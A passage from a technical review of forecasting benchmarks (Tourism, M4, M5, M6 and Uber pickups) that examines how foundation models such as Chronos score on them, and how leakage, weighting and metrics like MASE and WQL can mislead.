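| Chronos, smallest (20 million parameters) | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.218 |
| N-BEATS | 0.084 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| TFT | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.102 |
| SCUM | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.162 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Theta | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.209 |

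The largest Chronos model ties with Theta for first place on the quarterly series. On the monthly and yearly series, it is only slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast, and every statistical method in the table beats it. TFT is far ahead of everything else on the yearly series. It was trained on the histories of all 518 yearly series together, so if those series end in different years, some of its lead may come from the indirect leakage that Hewamalage and colleagues described for global models. A few very large series could also account for much of the lead, because WQL gives them more weight.

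Chronos looks worse on MASE. On the monthly series the largest model scores 1.761, behind the seasonal naive forecast (1.631) and well behind N-BEATS (1.486). On the yearly series it beats the naive forecast on WQL, but its MASE of 3.755 is worse than those of the naive forecast (3.552), SCUM (3.276) and Theta (3.078). The three smaller versions score between 3.900 and 4.048. Ansari and colleagues compute MASE from the median forecast alone, so on a typical yearly series a user who needed a single number would probably have done better to repeat last year's value.

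These MASE values are not comparable with Ellis's. He reports 3.01 for the naive forecast on the yearly series, while Ansari and colleagues report 3.552. The cause is unclear, but it cannot be a different season length, because that is one for yearly data.

Chronos has a more general weakness on yearly data. Its benchmark also includes the yearly series of M1, M3 and M4, and on these three sets and yearly Tourism, Theta's MASE is 13 to 18 percent lower than that of the largest Chronos model. Tourism is the only one of the four where that model also does worse than the naive forecast.

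The training data offer a partial explanation. Chronos's pretraining corpus had no yearly series, and its developers trained it largely on mixtures of real series at least 128 observations long. The median yearly Tourism history has 23. The lack of yearly series cannot be the whole reason, since the corpus had no quarterly series either. But a typical quarterly history has 102 observations and a seasonal pattern that repeats about 25 times, whereas a yearly one has only a level and perhaps a trend. Much of Chronos's advantage may come from seasonality, as McLaughlin concluded about the M1 models. The monthly result does not fit this explanation, because the seasonal naive forecast had a lower MASE than Chronos even though the monthly series are long and seasonal and the corpus included monthly data.

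The poor yearly scores are also mild evidence against direct leakage, because a model that had memorised the yearly test windows would be unlikely to score worse than the naive forecast on them.

### Shared shocks and public test values

Indirect leakage is harder to exclude, because travel to many destinations falls and recovers at the same time. If SARS did cause the 2003 fall in Y5, a corpus containing other East Asian arrivals through 2004 would include the rebound even if it left out Y5.

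Shared shocks also mean that the series provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The calculation used for M1 would require a method to win on about 54 percent of the 518 yearly series for the difference to be significant, but a method that happens to handle one regional crisis well may win on dozens of related series. Many of the series are also irregular, like Y5, so luck in forecasting a few breaks can change the average.

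The test values have been publicly available since at least October 2016, when Ellis released his Tcomp package, which also points to the original files on Hyndman's website. The Monash archive added its copy in 2020. Its *Tourism Yearly Dataset* (2020) holds all 518 series in a 37-kilobyte file, which a developer could add to a corpus of billions of observations without noticing. Meyer and colleagues deliberately used the monthly series as training data in their stock-index experiment.

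Even a clean score is limited evidence of how well a model forecasts other periods or other kinds of data. The collection was complete by October 2009, so it contains nothing from the collapse of travel in 2020 or the recovery afterwards. Every series measures tourism demand, so a model could do well on all three sets and still forecast electricity use or retail sales badly.

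## M4: 100,000 series of six frequencies

The fourth M-competition, M4, covered many fields and had more than thirty times as many series as M3. Researchers had by then tested methods on M3 for almost twenty years. In *The M4 competition*, an editorial introducing the results, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) suggest that methods had begun to overfit M3 and that some researchers had chosen settings to suit test values they already knew. In *The M4 Competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) list three changes from the earlier contests: many more series, the inclusion of machine-learning methods, and a score for prediction intervals as well as single-number forecasts.

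Entrants could submit forecasts from 1 January to 31 May 2018. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the organisers released the test values on 4 July. The first time-series foundation models appeared several years later. M4 is still used as a test set. For example, *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a change in how such models are trained.

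### How the organisers chose the series

The series come from ForeDeCk, a database of about 900,000 series that a forecasting group at the National Technical University of Athens compiled from public sources, mainly for business use. The organisers drew 100,000 at random in December 2017, although the round totals for yearly, quarterly and monthly series suggest they first set a quota for each frequency. They added a constant to 29 series so that no value fell below 10. They also removed the names and start dates so that nobody could look up the values to be forecast.

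| Field | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 6,538 | 6,020 | 10,975 | 112 | 1,476 | 0 | 25,121 |
| Finance | 6,519 | 5,305 | 10,987 | 164 | 1,559 | 0 | 24,534 |
| Macro | 3,903 | 5,315 | 10,016 | 41 | 127 | 0 | 19,402 |
| Industry | 3,716 | 4,637 | 10,017 | 6 | 422 | 0 | 18,798 |
| Demographic | 1,088 | 1,858 | 5,728 | 24 | 10 | 0 | 8,708 |
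| Other | 1,236 | 865 | 277 | 12 | 633 | 414 | 3,437 |
| All | 23,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 359 | 4,227 | 414 | 100,000 |
| Horizon | 6 | 8 | 18 | 13 | 14 | 48 | |

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, point out that yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95 percent of the collection and so dominate the overall results. Daily series count for more when a developer trains a model on M4, because they are much longer. The history lengths in the next table come from Castle and colleagues. The shares of values, which include the test windows, come from two later copies of the data, one on the data-sharing site OpenML and one in GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for foundation models.

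| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest history | 13 | 16 | 42 | 80 | 93 | 700 |
| Longest history | 835 | 866 | 2,794 | 2,597 | 9,919 | 960 |
| Share of all series (%) | 23.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of all values (%) | 3.4 | 9.5 | 44.5 | 1.5 | 39.7 | 1.5 |

### The overall weighted average

M4 ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), which compares a method with a benchmark called Naive2. For each series, the Naive2 program tests for seasonality. If it finds any, it divides out the seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the pattern back. Otherwise it repeats the last value. Castle and colleagues found the test detects seasonality too often, because it assumes neighbouring values are unrelated, but in M4 they are nearly always related.

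The score is the average of two ratios:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

The winning method had an sMAPE of 11.374 and a MASE of 1.536, while Naive2 had 13.564 and 1.912. The ratios of the winner's errors to Naive2's are 0.839 and 0.803, which average to an OWA of 0.821, compared with 1 for Naive2.

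The organisers averaged each measure over all the series before dividing, so series with large errors count for more. Suppose a method cuts the MASE from 1 to 0.5 on one series but raises it from 9 to 10 on another. The average rises from 5 to 5.25, a ratio of 1.05, whereas averaging the two series' own ratios would have given 0.81. In M4 this gives more influence to the yearly series, on which the winner's MASE was about 3. They made up 23 percent of the collection but accounted for almost half of the winner's average MASE.

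M4 also computes MASE with a season length of one for weekly and daily data. Castle and colleagues, who entered the competition, learned this only after it ended. This would explain why the naive and seasonal naive forecasts had identical MASE scores on daily M4 in the Chronos results.

For prediction intervals, the organisers asked for lower and upper limits that should contain the actual value 95 percent of the time. The score for each step, where lower is better, is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the actual value falls outside it, all divided by the scale used in MASE. Before scaling, an interval from 100 to 120 scores 20 if the actual value is 115, and 20 + 40 × 3 = 140 if it is 123. Entrants therefore could not do well by submitting intervals that were too narrow.

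### What the organisers found

Forty-nine entries were valid. The main statistical benchmark, Comb, was an unweighted average of three exponential smoothing methods and had an OWA of 0.898. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and achieved an sMAPE 9.4 percent lower than Comb's. Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues came second with an OWA of 0.838. They averaged the forecasts from a set of standard methods, using a machine-learning model trained to set the weights based on features of each series.

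The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that none of the six entries using only machine learning was more accurate than Comb, and only one beat Naive2. It also reports that the two leading methods had 95 percent prediction intervals that were about right, whereas earlier methods had considerably understated the uncertainty.

As Petropoulos and Makridakis note, the top two methods both used information from many series to forecast each one. Global and foundation models rely on the same idea. The six machine-learning entries failed, but a later neural network did better. In 2019, Boris Oreshkin and colleagues published N-BEATS, a network without a statistical component, and reported an OWA of 0.795 on M4. Unlike Smyl, they worked after the test values had become public.

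The size of M4 makes small differences between methods look more certain than they are. If all 100,000 series were independent, a method would need to beat another on only about 50.3 percent of them for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. Castle and colleagues forecast yearly M3 and M4 data one step ahead from twelve successive origins. Average errors varied about as much between origins on the 23,000 M4 series as on the 645 M3 series. If the series were independent, the random variation should have been about six times smaller in M4. The ranking of the methods also changed between origins, and Castle and colleagues concluded that rankings might be about as uncertain in M4 as in M3.

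In the organisers' significance test, the winner's average rank did not differ significantly from those of the next four methods. Fotios Petropoulos later found that taking the median of the six best entries' forecasts gave significantly better ranks than any single entry, though the combination's accuracy scores were only level with theirs.

### How the winning method works

Smyl's method gives each series its own smoothing formula but uses a shared neural network to predict where the series will go. It works as follows for seasonal data:

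1. Exponential smoothing tracks the level $l_t$ of a series and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for each part of the cycle. With smoothing weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the updates are

$$l_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+S} = \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\gamma)\,s_t$$

2. The program takes a window of recent values, divides each by its seasonal factor and by the latest level, and takes logarithms. Series of very different sizes now look alike.
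3. A recurrent neural network, which reads values in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, receives the window and the series' field. It predicts the next H values in the same adjusted form.
4. The program reverses the adjustment. If the latest level is 200, the network predicts growth to 1.05 times that level, and the seasonal factor for the coming quarter is 0.9, the forecast is 200 × 1.05 × 0.9 = 189.
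5. Training compares such forecasts with later values in the history. It then adjusts the network's shared weights together with each series' own $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and starting seasonal factors.
6. Smyl trained several networks for each frequency and averaged their forecasts.

Ordinary exponential smoothing extends a series' own latest trend. Smyl's formula has no trend term, so the network has to predict the trend from what it learned across thousands of series.

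Learning across series also allows the indirect leakage that Hewamalage and colleagues described. Castle and colleagues mention this risk in M4 but didn't investigate whether leakage helped any entry. A team from Estonia investigated this for its own entry.

### Daily series that match one another

*Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes an entry by 24 students and an instructor at the University of Tartu that came second on the daily data. The entry combined five statistical methods with a search for matching series, which the team called the correlator.

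The correlator takes the last 14 days of the series to be forecast and compares them with every 14-day stretch in all 4,227 daily histories, provided that at least 14 more days follow. If the best correlation is 0.9999 or higher, it copies the following 14 days, after adjusting their average and spread to fit the target series. A second rule rejects a forecast that varies far more than the recent data. With windows of four days instead of 14, the copying step looks like this:

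| | Matched stretch | Next four days |
|---|---|---|
| Other series | 10, 12, 11, 13 | 14, 12, 15, 16 |
| Target series | 20, 24, 22, 26 | 28, 24, 30, 32 (forecast) |

The correlator has no model of trends or seasons. It works only if another series in the collection contains nearly the same movements.

| Method on the daily series | OWA |
|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 1.000 |
| Exponential smoothing, the team's best single method | 0.996 |
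| Median of the five statistical methods | 0.995 |
| Comb benchmark | 0.979 |
| Submitted entry, with two programming errors | 0.930 |
| Corrected entry | 0.903 |
| Corrected entry, correlation threshold lowered to 0.999 | 0.863 |

Nearly all of the entry's advantage came from copying. One of the programming errors had limited the correlator to about half of the series. The corrected version used it on 518 series, where its OWA was 0.092, meaning that its errors were roughly a tenth of the naive forecast's. The team found the better threshold after the test values were released, so the 0.863 depends on hindsight.

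With the same threshold, the correlator also found usable matches outside the daily data, for 25 hourly series (OWA 0.028), 450 quarterly series (0.128), 178 yearly series (0.444) and 1,357 monthly series (0.580). These are at most 6 percent of the series at each frequency.

To find out where the matches came from, Ingel and colleagues slid each daily series along every other one and measured the correlation over the whole overlap. After discarding matches caused by a single jump, they had 1,004 series, almost a quarter of the daily set, whose latest stretch closely matched part of a series. Some overlaps ran to about 4,000 days. They sorted the matches into four groups:

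| Type of match | Series | OWA when copied |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a series repeats its own earlier part | 12 | 0.482 |
| Each of two series ends like the beginning of the other | 202 | 0.030 |
| Two series match on the same dates | 23 | 0.202 |
| Two series match on different dates | 767 | 0.166 |

When two series match on the same dates, one can reveal the other's test values. For example, if the histories of two closely related prices end in 2010 and 2012, the second covers the two weeks that an entrant has to forecast for the first. Entrants could not tell that they were using later data, because the organisers had withheld the start dates.

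The use of future data explains only part of the correlator's success. Using the start dates published after the contest, the team found that the correlator had drawn on future data in 26 percent of cases. When they restricted it to past data, its OWA was 0.917 with the original threshold and 0.895 with the lower one. The lower threshold preserved about three quarters of the gain over the five statistical methods.

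Ingel and colleagues suspect errors in the source databases, because real quantities rarely repeat another quantity's past almost exactly. If one series is cut into three pieces and rearranged, it almost exactly matches another. Two others supposedly start on the same date but match only when one is shifted. In their discussion, Ingel and colleagues attribute the success in forecasting from past data entirely to such errors, but in their conclusion they say only that they can't rule this out. The 26 percent is also uncertain, because it depends on start dates that may be wrong.

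The developer of a foundation model can withhold every M4 test window from training and still train on many of the same values, shifted or rescaled. Removing exact duplicates would miss most of these copies. Standard methods also improve little on the Naïve 2 benchmark in the daily set, as the scores for exponential smoothing and Comb show. If a model trained on the daily histories reaches an OWA of 0.90, the matches may be the reason, and its developers could check by scoring the unmatched series separately.

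### Does the same quantity appear at several frequencies?

Statistical agencies often publish the same quantity by month, quarter and year, and M4's source database, ForeDeCk, drew on public sources. M4 could therefore contain monthly and quarterly versions of the same series. This overlap would matter for a model such as Chronos, which was trained on monthly M4 data and evaluated zero-shot on quarterly M4. If the monthly history runs past the quarterly forecast origin, a developer could add up the months to get the quarterly test values.

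Ingel and colleagues searched only within each frequency, so their results do not settle the question. The published information does not settle it either, because GitHub's *M4 methods*, a copy of the organisers' repository, gives each series' identifier, field, frequency, horizon and start date, but not what the series measures.

The random draw limits the overlap. If the organisers had sampled every frequency at the same rate, a quarterly series with a monthly version in ForeDeCk would have had about a one-in-nine chance of that version also entering M4. The true rates may differ because of the quotas. Researchers could check for overlap directly by converting the monthly series to quarterly totals, averages and end-of-quarter values, then searching the real quarterly series for matches. They would need to allow for time shifts because the start dates are unreliable. Until someone does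 this, a zero-shot score on quarterly M4 from a model trained on monthly M4 should be treated as possibly affected by indirect leakage.

### How representative is M4?

*Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality* uses M4 as the standard against which it compares older benchmarks, so the comparison cannot show that M4 itself is representative. Three of the paper's four authors also organised M4.

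M4 is a random sample of ForeDeCk, a database compiled from public sources, so it favours official statistics and market data over firms' internal records. Its series also contain no zeros, so it cannot test forecasts for products that sell only occasionally. Only 5 percent of the series are weekly, daily or hourly.

Practitioners raised related concerns. Brundage (2019) and his Google colleague Chris Fry praised the contest in their commentary *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, but saw differences between it and the problems they had worked on. They suggested five real forecasting challenges for future competitions. Michael Gilliland of the software company SAS asked whether machine learning added enough accuracy to justify its cost. Tim Januschowski and colleagues at Amazon argued that there is no major methodological distinction between machine-learning and statistical models. If they are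 right, the result about "pure" machine learning depends partly on how the organisers labelled the entries.

Castle and colleagues objected to the anonymity of the data because, without names and dates, forecasters could not use knowledge of the subject or model related series together. The organisers had a good reason for it, since an entrant who recognised a series could have looked up its test values. But hiding the dates also hid the matches found by Ingel and colleagues at Tartu, who recommend that future organisers publish the dates.

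In reply to the doubts about realism, Petropoulos and Makridakis argued that a fully representative competition might have to include all the data that anyone needs to forecast, with any useful background information, and take place in real time. They compared competitions to laboratory experiments, which can teach something without reproducing the world. This is a reasonable defence of M4 as an experiment, but it does not justify using an M4 score to estimate accuracy on, say, hospital admissions. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) later moved towards the critics' position by proposing a forecasting "athlon" of several contests with different characteristics, because a single contest can hardly capture every challenge.

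### Copies that differ

The yearly M4 series exist in at least two versions. OpenML's *M4-competition-yearly* (2024) has all 23,000 series and 858,458 observations, and its longest series has 841 observations (835 in the longest history plus six test values). Chronos lists the same number of series and the same maximum length. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) lists 22,974 series with 845,109 observations, and its longest series has 284.

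The difference is 26 series and 13,349 values, or about 513 values per missing series. This suggests that someone dropped the longest series and left the others intact. One possible reason is that the standard date format in pandas, a Python data library, covers only the years 1677 to 2262. A yearly series of 841 observations cannot fit into that range, and one of 300 fits only with a suitable start date.

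A business database is also unlikely to contain 841 years of annual data, so some of these series probably have the wrong frequency label. If so, leaving them out may improve the test. These series make up about 0.1 percent of the yearly set, so omitting them should hardly change an average that weights every series equally.

The dates also differ between copies. The source for the OpenML version gives two-digit years, so "17" could mean 1817, 1917 or 2017. The uploader moved any series that ran beyond 2018 back by a century at a time until it ended by 2018. The resulting dates are usable, but a researcher looking for series that cover the same period cannot treat them as original records.

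The M4 daily sets from OpenML and GIFT-Eval also match, with 4,227 series and 10,023,836 values each. In *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) criticise what they call a GIFT-Eval trend of stretching the M-competition horizons ten or fifteen times. But Aksu and colleagues keep the original horizons for M4 in GIFT-Eval.

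GIFT-Eval puts all its M4 series under economics and finance, even the 414 hourly ones that the organisers had classed as "other". That category contains no other data, so its score reflects performance on M4 alone. Google's TimesFM has the lowest probabilistic error there, 27 percent below the seasonal naive forecast and 12 percent below ARIMA, but Olivares and colleagues report that TimesFM was trained on M4.

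## M5 and M6: Walmart sales and live financial forecasts

Commentators on M4 had asked for data closer to the problems businesses face. For M5, the American retailer Walmart supplied daily sales records from ten of its stores. M5 was the first M-competition whose series contained many zeros. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams took part on Kaggle between March and June 2020.

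### What M5 contains

The data are daily unit sales of 3,049 products at each store, which makes 30,490 product-store series. Adding these up in different ways gives 42,840 series at 12 levels of aggregation.

| Level | What one series covers | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All sales | 1 |
| 2 | A state (California, Texas or Wisconsin) | 3 |
| 3 | A store | 10 |
| 4 | A category (food, household or hobbies) | 3 |
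| 5 | A department | 7 |
| 6–9 | A category or department within one state or store | 130 |
| 10 | A product in all stores | 3,049 |
| 11 | A product in one state | 9,147 |
| 12 | A product in one store | 30,490 |

Teams forecast only level 12, and the organisers summed those forecasts to get the other levels. Teams also received each product's weekly price in each store, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with benefits from SNAP, a federal food-assistance programme.

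The records start in January 2011, and the test window is the 28 days from 23 May to 19 June 2016. Teams could practise on the preceding 28 days, for which Kaggle showed their scores on a public leaderboard. The test window had no leaderboard, so teams could not infer its values from their scores, as entrants in the Tourism contest may have done.

### The weighted score

M5 replaced the absolute errors of MASE with squared ones. The root mean squared scaled error of one series is

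$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h})^2}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

The denominator is the mean squared error of the naive forecast on the history, which begins with the first day on which the product sold. The final score, WRMSSE, is a weighted sum over all 42,840 series:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i} w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}}$$

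Each series is weighted by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the history. The 12 levels carry equal weight, so the 154 series at levels 1 to 9 determine three quarters of the score.

### How the winner beat exponential smoothing

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with a WRMSSE of 0.520, 22.4 percent lower than the best benchmark's. That benchmark fitted exponential smoothing to each product-store series and added up the forecasts. Only 415 teams, or 7.5 percent, beat it.

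Im used LightGBM, a program that builds a long sequence of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. He trained one model for each store, each category within a store and each department within a store, 110 in all. Each model had two versions, one of which fed its own forecasts back in as inputs for later days. The forecast for a product was the average of the six versions that covered it. He trained the models on past sales, prices, events and the calendar, using an objective suited to data with many zeros and a few large values. He tested them on the last four 28-day periods before the test window and looked at both the average error and how much the errors varied.

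Nearly all of the gain came from the higher levels. The 50 best teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40 percent on total sales but by only 3 percent at levels 10 to 12. Likewise, when the organisers added promotions and events to one of their exponential smoothing benchmarks, its error fell by 25.5 percent on total sales but rose by 0.2 percent at the product-store level.

### How much of the ranking was luck

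Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, checked whether the ranking would hold on similar data. They repeatedly split the product-store series into two random halves, ranked the methods on each half and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Under the official score, the average correlation for the top five entries was 0.29. They also compared the first 14 test days with the last 14 and found a correlation of −0.14 for the top 50 entries, so doing well in the first fortnight did not predict doing well in the second.

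This is largely because the weighting makes so much of the score depend on a few highly aggregated series. At the product-store level alone, the correlations for the top 50 were 0.93 between halves and 0.74 between fortnights. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that the exact order of the teams is unreliable but broader findings, such as the strength of decision trees, probably hold.

The order also changes when every series counts equally. By average rank across all series, Im came 13th among the top 50, and the runner-up fell behind the exponential smoothing benchmark.

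### What tests of foundation models leave out

Most tests of foundation models use a much reduced version of M5. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos on only the product-store series, gave it only past sales and scored it with MASE and WQL. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) names WRMSSE as the official measure but reports its zero-shot results as average squared and absolute errors.

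Dropping the upper levels leaves the product-store level, where rankings are more stable, but it removes the levels at which the best M5 methods were clearly better than exponential smoothing. It also leaves open whether a model's small errors cancel out or add up in the total for a store. Without data on prices and events, a model cannot anticipate a promotion. If every series has equal weight, a product that sells once a week counts as much as a bestseller.

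*Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) provides a fuller test on M5, comparing foundation models with decision trees and other methods while keeping the data on prices, events and SNAP days. It measures error with WRMSSE at all 12 aggregation levels over four 28-day windows between November 2015 and February 2016.

Leakage is a further problem, because the organisers published the test values in 2020. *AME-TS* (2026) introduces a foundation model pretrained without M5, and avoids a zero-shot comparison with other foundation models because many recent ones had trained on M5. After further training on M5, the model reached a WRMSSE of 0.506, slightly better than Im's 0.520. The paper reports errors 13 to 22 percent below his for individual products. That gap is surprisingly large, given that the top 50 teams all scored between 0.875 and 0.912 at the product-store level, so it would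 be worth checking that both errors were calculated the same way. The AME-TS result also came after the test values were public, unlike Im's.

### Why an all-zero forecast can score well

Suppose a product sells 2 units on one day of a ten-day test window, 3 on another and none on the other eight. One forecast is zero for every day, and another is 0.5 for every day, which is the true daily average.

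| Forecast for every day | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Forecast of total sales (actual: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 5 |

The all-zero forecast has the lower absolute error, but a shop that relied on it would never restock. The median minimises absolute error, and the median is zero whenever more than half the days have no sales. MASE divides both errors by the same number, so it ranks the two forecasts the same way. The M5 organisers chose squared errors because the mean minimises them.

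WQL is somewhat better because it rewards forecasts that allow for a possible sale. With the nine usual quantile levels, an all-zero forecast always gets a WQL of exactly 1 on sales data. In the example, raising only the 0.9 quantile to 2 units lowers the score to 0.91, but no forecast does better than zero at the other eight levels.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues multiplied each leading M5 entry's forecasts by whatever constant between 0 and 2 gave the lowest error. For sMAPE at the product-store level, the best constant was zero for every entry. In *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025), the all-zero forecast had the best MASE on three real datasets of sporadic demand. On one of them it scored 1.84, compared with 2.08 for TSB, a method designed for such data.

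Foundation models can also score well on sporadic demand by forecasting close to zero. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3 on simulated sporadic demand. Its median forecast had a MASE between 0.683 and 0.780, depending on history length, but the all-zero forecast did better, at 0.668 to 0.718. TimesFM-3's apparent advantage over classical methods came from its near-zero forecasts, which would have left shelves persistently empty.

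It is less clear how many M5 series have this problem. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) classes 29,003 of them as intermittent, meaning that sales occur on average more than 1.32 days apart. But a series can meet that threshold with only a quarter of its days at zero, and its median is zero only if at least half are. Evaluators can check for the problem by including an all-zero forecast as a baseline. This baseline also makes sense for rainfall, where MASE is similarly insensitive because most days are dry.

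### One retailer, one month

All M5 series share the same four test weeks, which include Memorial Day but not Thanksgiving or Christmas. A method that happened to suit early summer 2016 could therefore score well on thousands of series at once.

In *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared the M5 data with sales from two grocery chains to find out whether Walmart's sales resemble those of other shops. Corporación Favorita in Ecuador provided 174,654 series, and a Greek supermarket chain provided 7,248, which ran into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They calculated 42 features of each series, such as its trend and share of zeros, and used them to map the series so that similar ones lie close together. They then divided the map into 900 squares. Only 2.5 percent of the Ecuadorian series and 0.4 percent of the Greek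 ones were in squares without any M5 series.

Theodorou and colleagues, three of whom had organised M5, concluded that the datasets differ little. Their test is lenient, though, because a single M5 series is enough to cover a square that holds hundreds of series from another chain. The mix of series differs considerably, since by their classification about 90 percent of the M5 series have frequent days without sales, compared with 71 percent of the Greek and 56 percent of the Ecuadorian series. M5 thus contains most kinds of grocery series, but an average score on it gives more weight to slow-moving products than an average for either of the other chains would. The study covered only physical grocery stores and ignored prices and promotions, so it offers little guidance on online shops or pharmacies.

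### M6: forecasts made before the outcomes existed

M6 teams forecast values that did not exist yet, whereas the M5 test values were already in Walmart's files when teams entered. In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) selected 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single stock. Starting in March 2022, teams submitted forecasts for the next four weeks, waited for the results and then forecast again, for 12 rounds.

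Teams did not forecast prices. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the second fifth, and so on. The ranked probability score compares these probabilities $f_k$ with the outcome $q_k$, which is 1 for the fifth in which the asset ended up and 0 for the others:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{j} q_k - \sum_{k=1}^{j} f_k\right)^2$$

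Lower scores are better, and near misses add less to the score than distant ones. A team that was certain an asset would finish in the top fifth scored 0 if the asset did and 0.8 if it finished in the bottom fifth. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 0.2. It scored 0.24 on assets in the top and bottom fifths, 0.12 on those in the second and fourth, and 0.08 on those in the middle. Each fifth holds 20 assets, so the benchmark's average score was always 0.16.

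Only 38 of the 163 teams that entered from the start beat this benchmark over the year, all by less than 2.5 percent. Even these 38 were overconfident. Outcomes to which they gave a probability well above 0.3 happened less often than they had predicted.

Teams also chose a portfolio, which the organisers scored by dividing its return by the variability of its daily returns. 47 teams beat an equal investment in all 100 assets, but only 11 beat both this benchmark and the forecasting one. Across teams, forecasting accuracy and investment results were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). The organisers found little evidence that the ten best investment results came from superior insight, and they thought luck had played a part.

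The forecasting results are harder to attribute to luck alone. Three of the 163 teams beat the benchmark in all 12 rounds. If each round had been a coin toss, the expected number would have been 0.04. Some teams probably had skill, but their advantage over the benchmark was tiny.

As in M2, live scoring ruled out leakage of the test values, so the M6 organisers could name the assets and let teams use any information they liked, whereas in M4 they had to hide names and dates. However, M6 produced little data. It had 1,200 outcomes in a year, compared with more than 850,000 values in the M5 test window at the product-store level alone. The M6 outcomes were also not independent, because one asset can enter the top fifth only if another leaves it. Many M6 teams lost interest, and only 26 of the 163 submitted new forecasts in every round. Makridakis and colleagues thought two to five years would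 have been a better length for studying markets, but a longer contest would probably have lost even more teams.

Financial returns are also unusually hard to predict, so a poor result on M6 would not show that a model is bad at forecasting sales or electricity use. The protection against leakage ended with the contest, because the prices used in M6 are now public and a foundation model whose training data includes the 2022 market may have been trained on those prices. Live benchmarks for foundation models avoid this by continually adding new observations.

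## Uber TLC: pickups in New York in early 2015

The Uber data comes from a journalists' records request, whereas the M-competition and Tourism datasets come from forecasting contests. FiveThirtyEight, an American data journalism site, filed the request on 20 July 2015 with New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), the city agency that licenses taxis and for-hire cars. The commission sent the files in three batches that August and September. FiveThirtyEight used them for four articles, including one on whether Uber was making rush-hour traffic worse, and put them on GitHub. All of the data was public years before anyone tested a foundation model on it.

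The documentation, reproduced in Baselight's *Uber Pickups In New York City*, lists 4.5 million Uber pickups from April to September 2014 and 14.3 million from January to June 2015. The 2014 files give the coordinates of each pickup, while the 2015 file gives only the ID number of its taxi zone, an area roughly the size of a neighbourhood.

### What one series is

The benchmark covers only the 2015 period. Amazon's GluonTS code uses the same function to generate a daily and an hourly version, changing only the frequency and the horizon.

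| | Daily version | Hourly version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 262 | 262 |
| Values per series | 181 | 4,344 |
| Horizon | 7 days | 24 hours |
| Test window (2015) | 24–30 June | 30 June |

The series lengths match the 2015 source file, which runs from 1 January to 30 June, or 181 days (4,344 hours). Carrion (2022) gives these dates for an enriched copy of the file in *NYC-Uber-Pickups-with-Weather-and-Holidays*.

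Each series is most likely the number of pickups in one taxi zone. Chronos's developers describe the data as pickups from various locations, and the zone number is the only location in the 2015 file. The number of series also matches the 262 zone numbers that *Constructing Human Mobility Tensor on NYC Rideshare Trip Data*, a tutorial, finds in the city's ride records for April and May 2024. Those records are nine years newer, so the match is good evidence but not proof.

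The average zone had about 300 pickups a day, or 12 to 13 an hour, but zones varied widely. According to *New York City Uber Rides* (2021), Manhattan's share of pickups ranged from 66 percent on Sundays to 75 percent on Tuesdays, while Staten Island's was never more than about 0.1 percent on any day of the week. At the average volume, 0.1 percent is about 80 pickups a day, or three an hour, across all of Staten Island's zones. Many hourly series there must be mostly zeros, so they have the same problem as the slow-selling products in M5, where a forecast of zero can score well.

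On this dataset, WQL mostly reflects forecast accuracy in Manhattan, while MASE gives a zone on Staten Island the same weight as one in Midtown.

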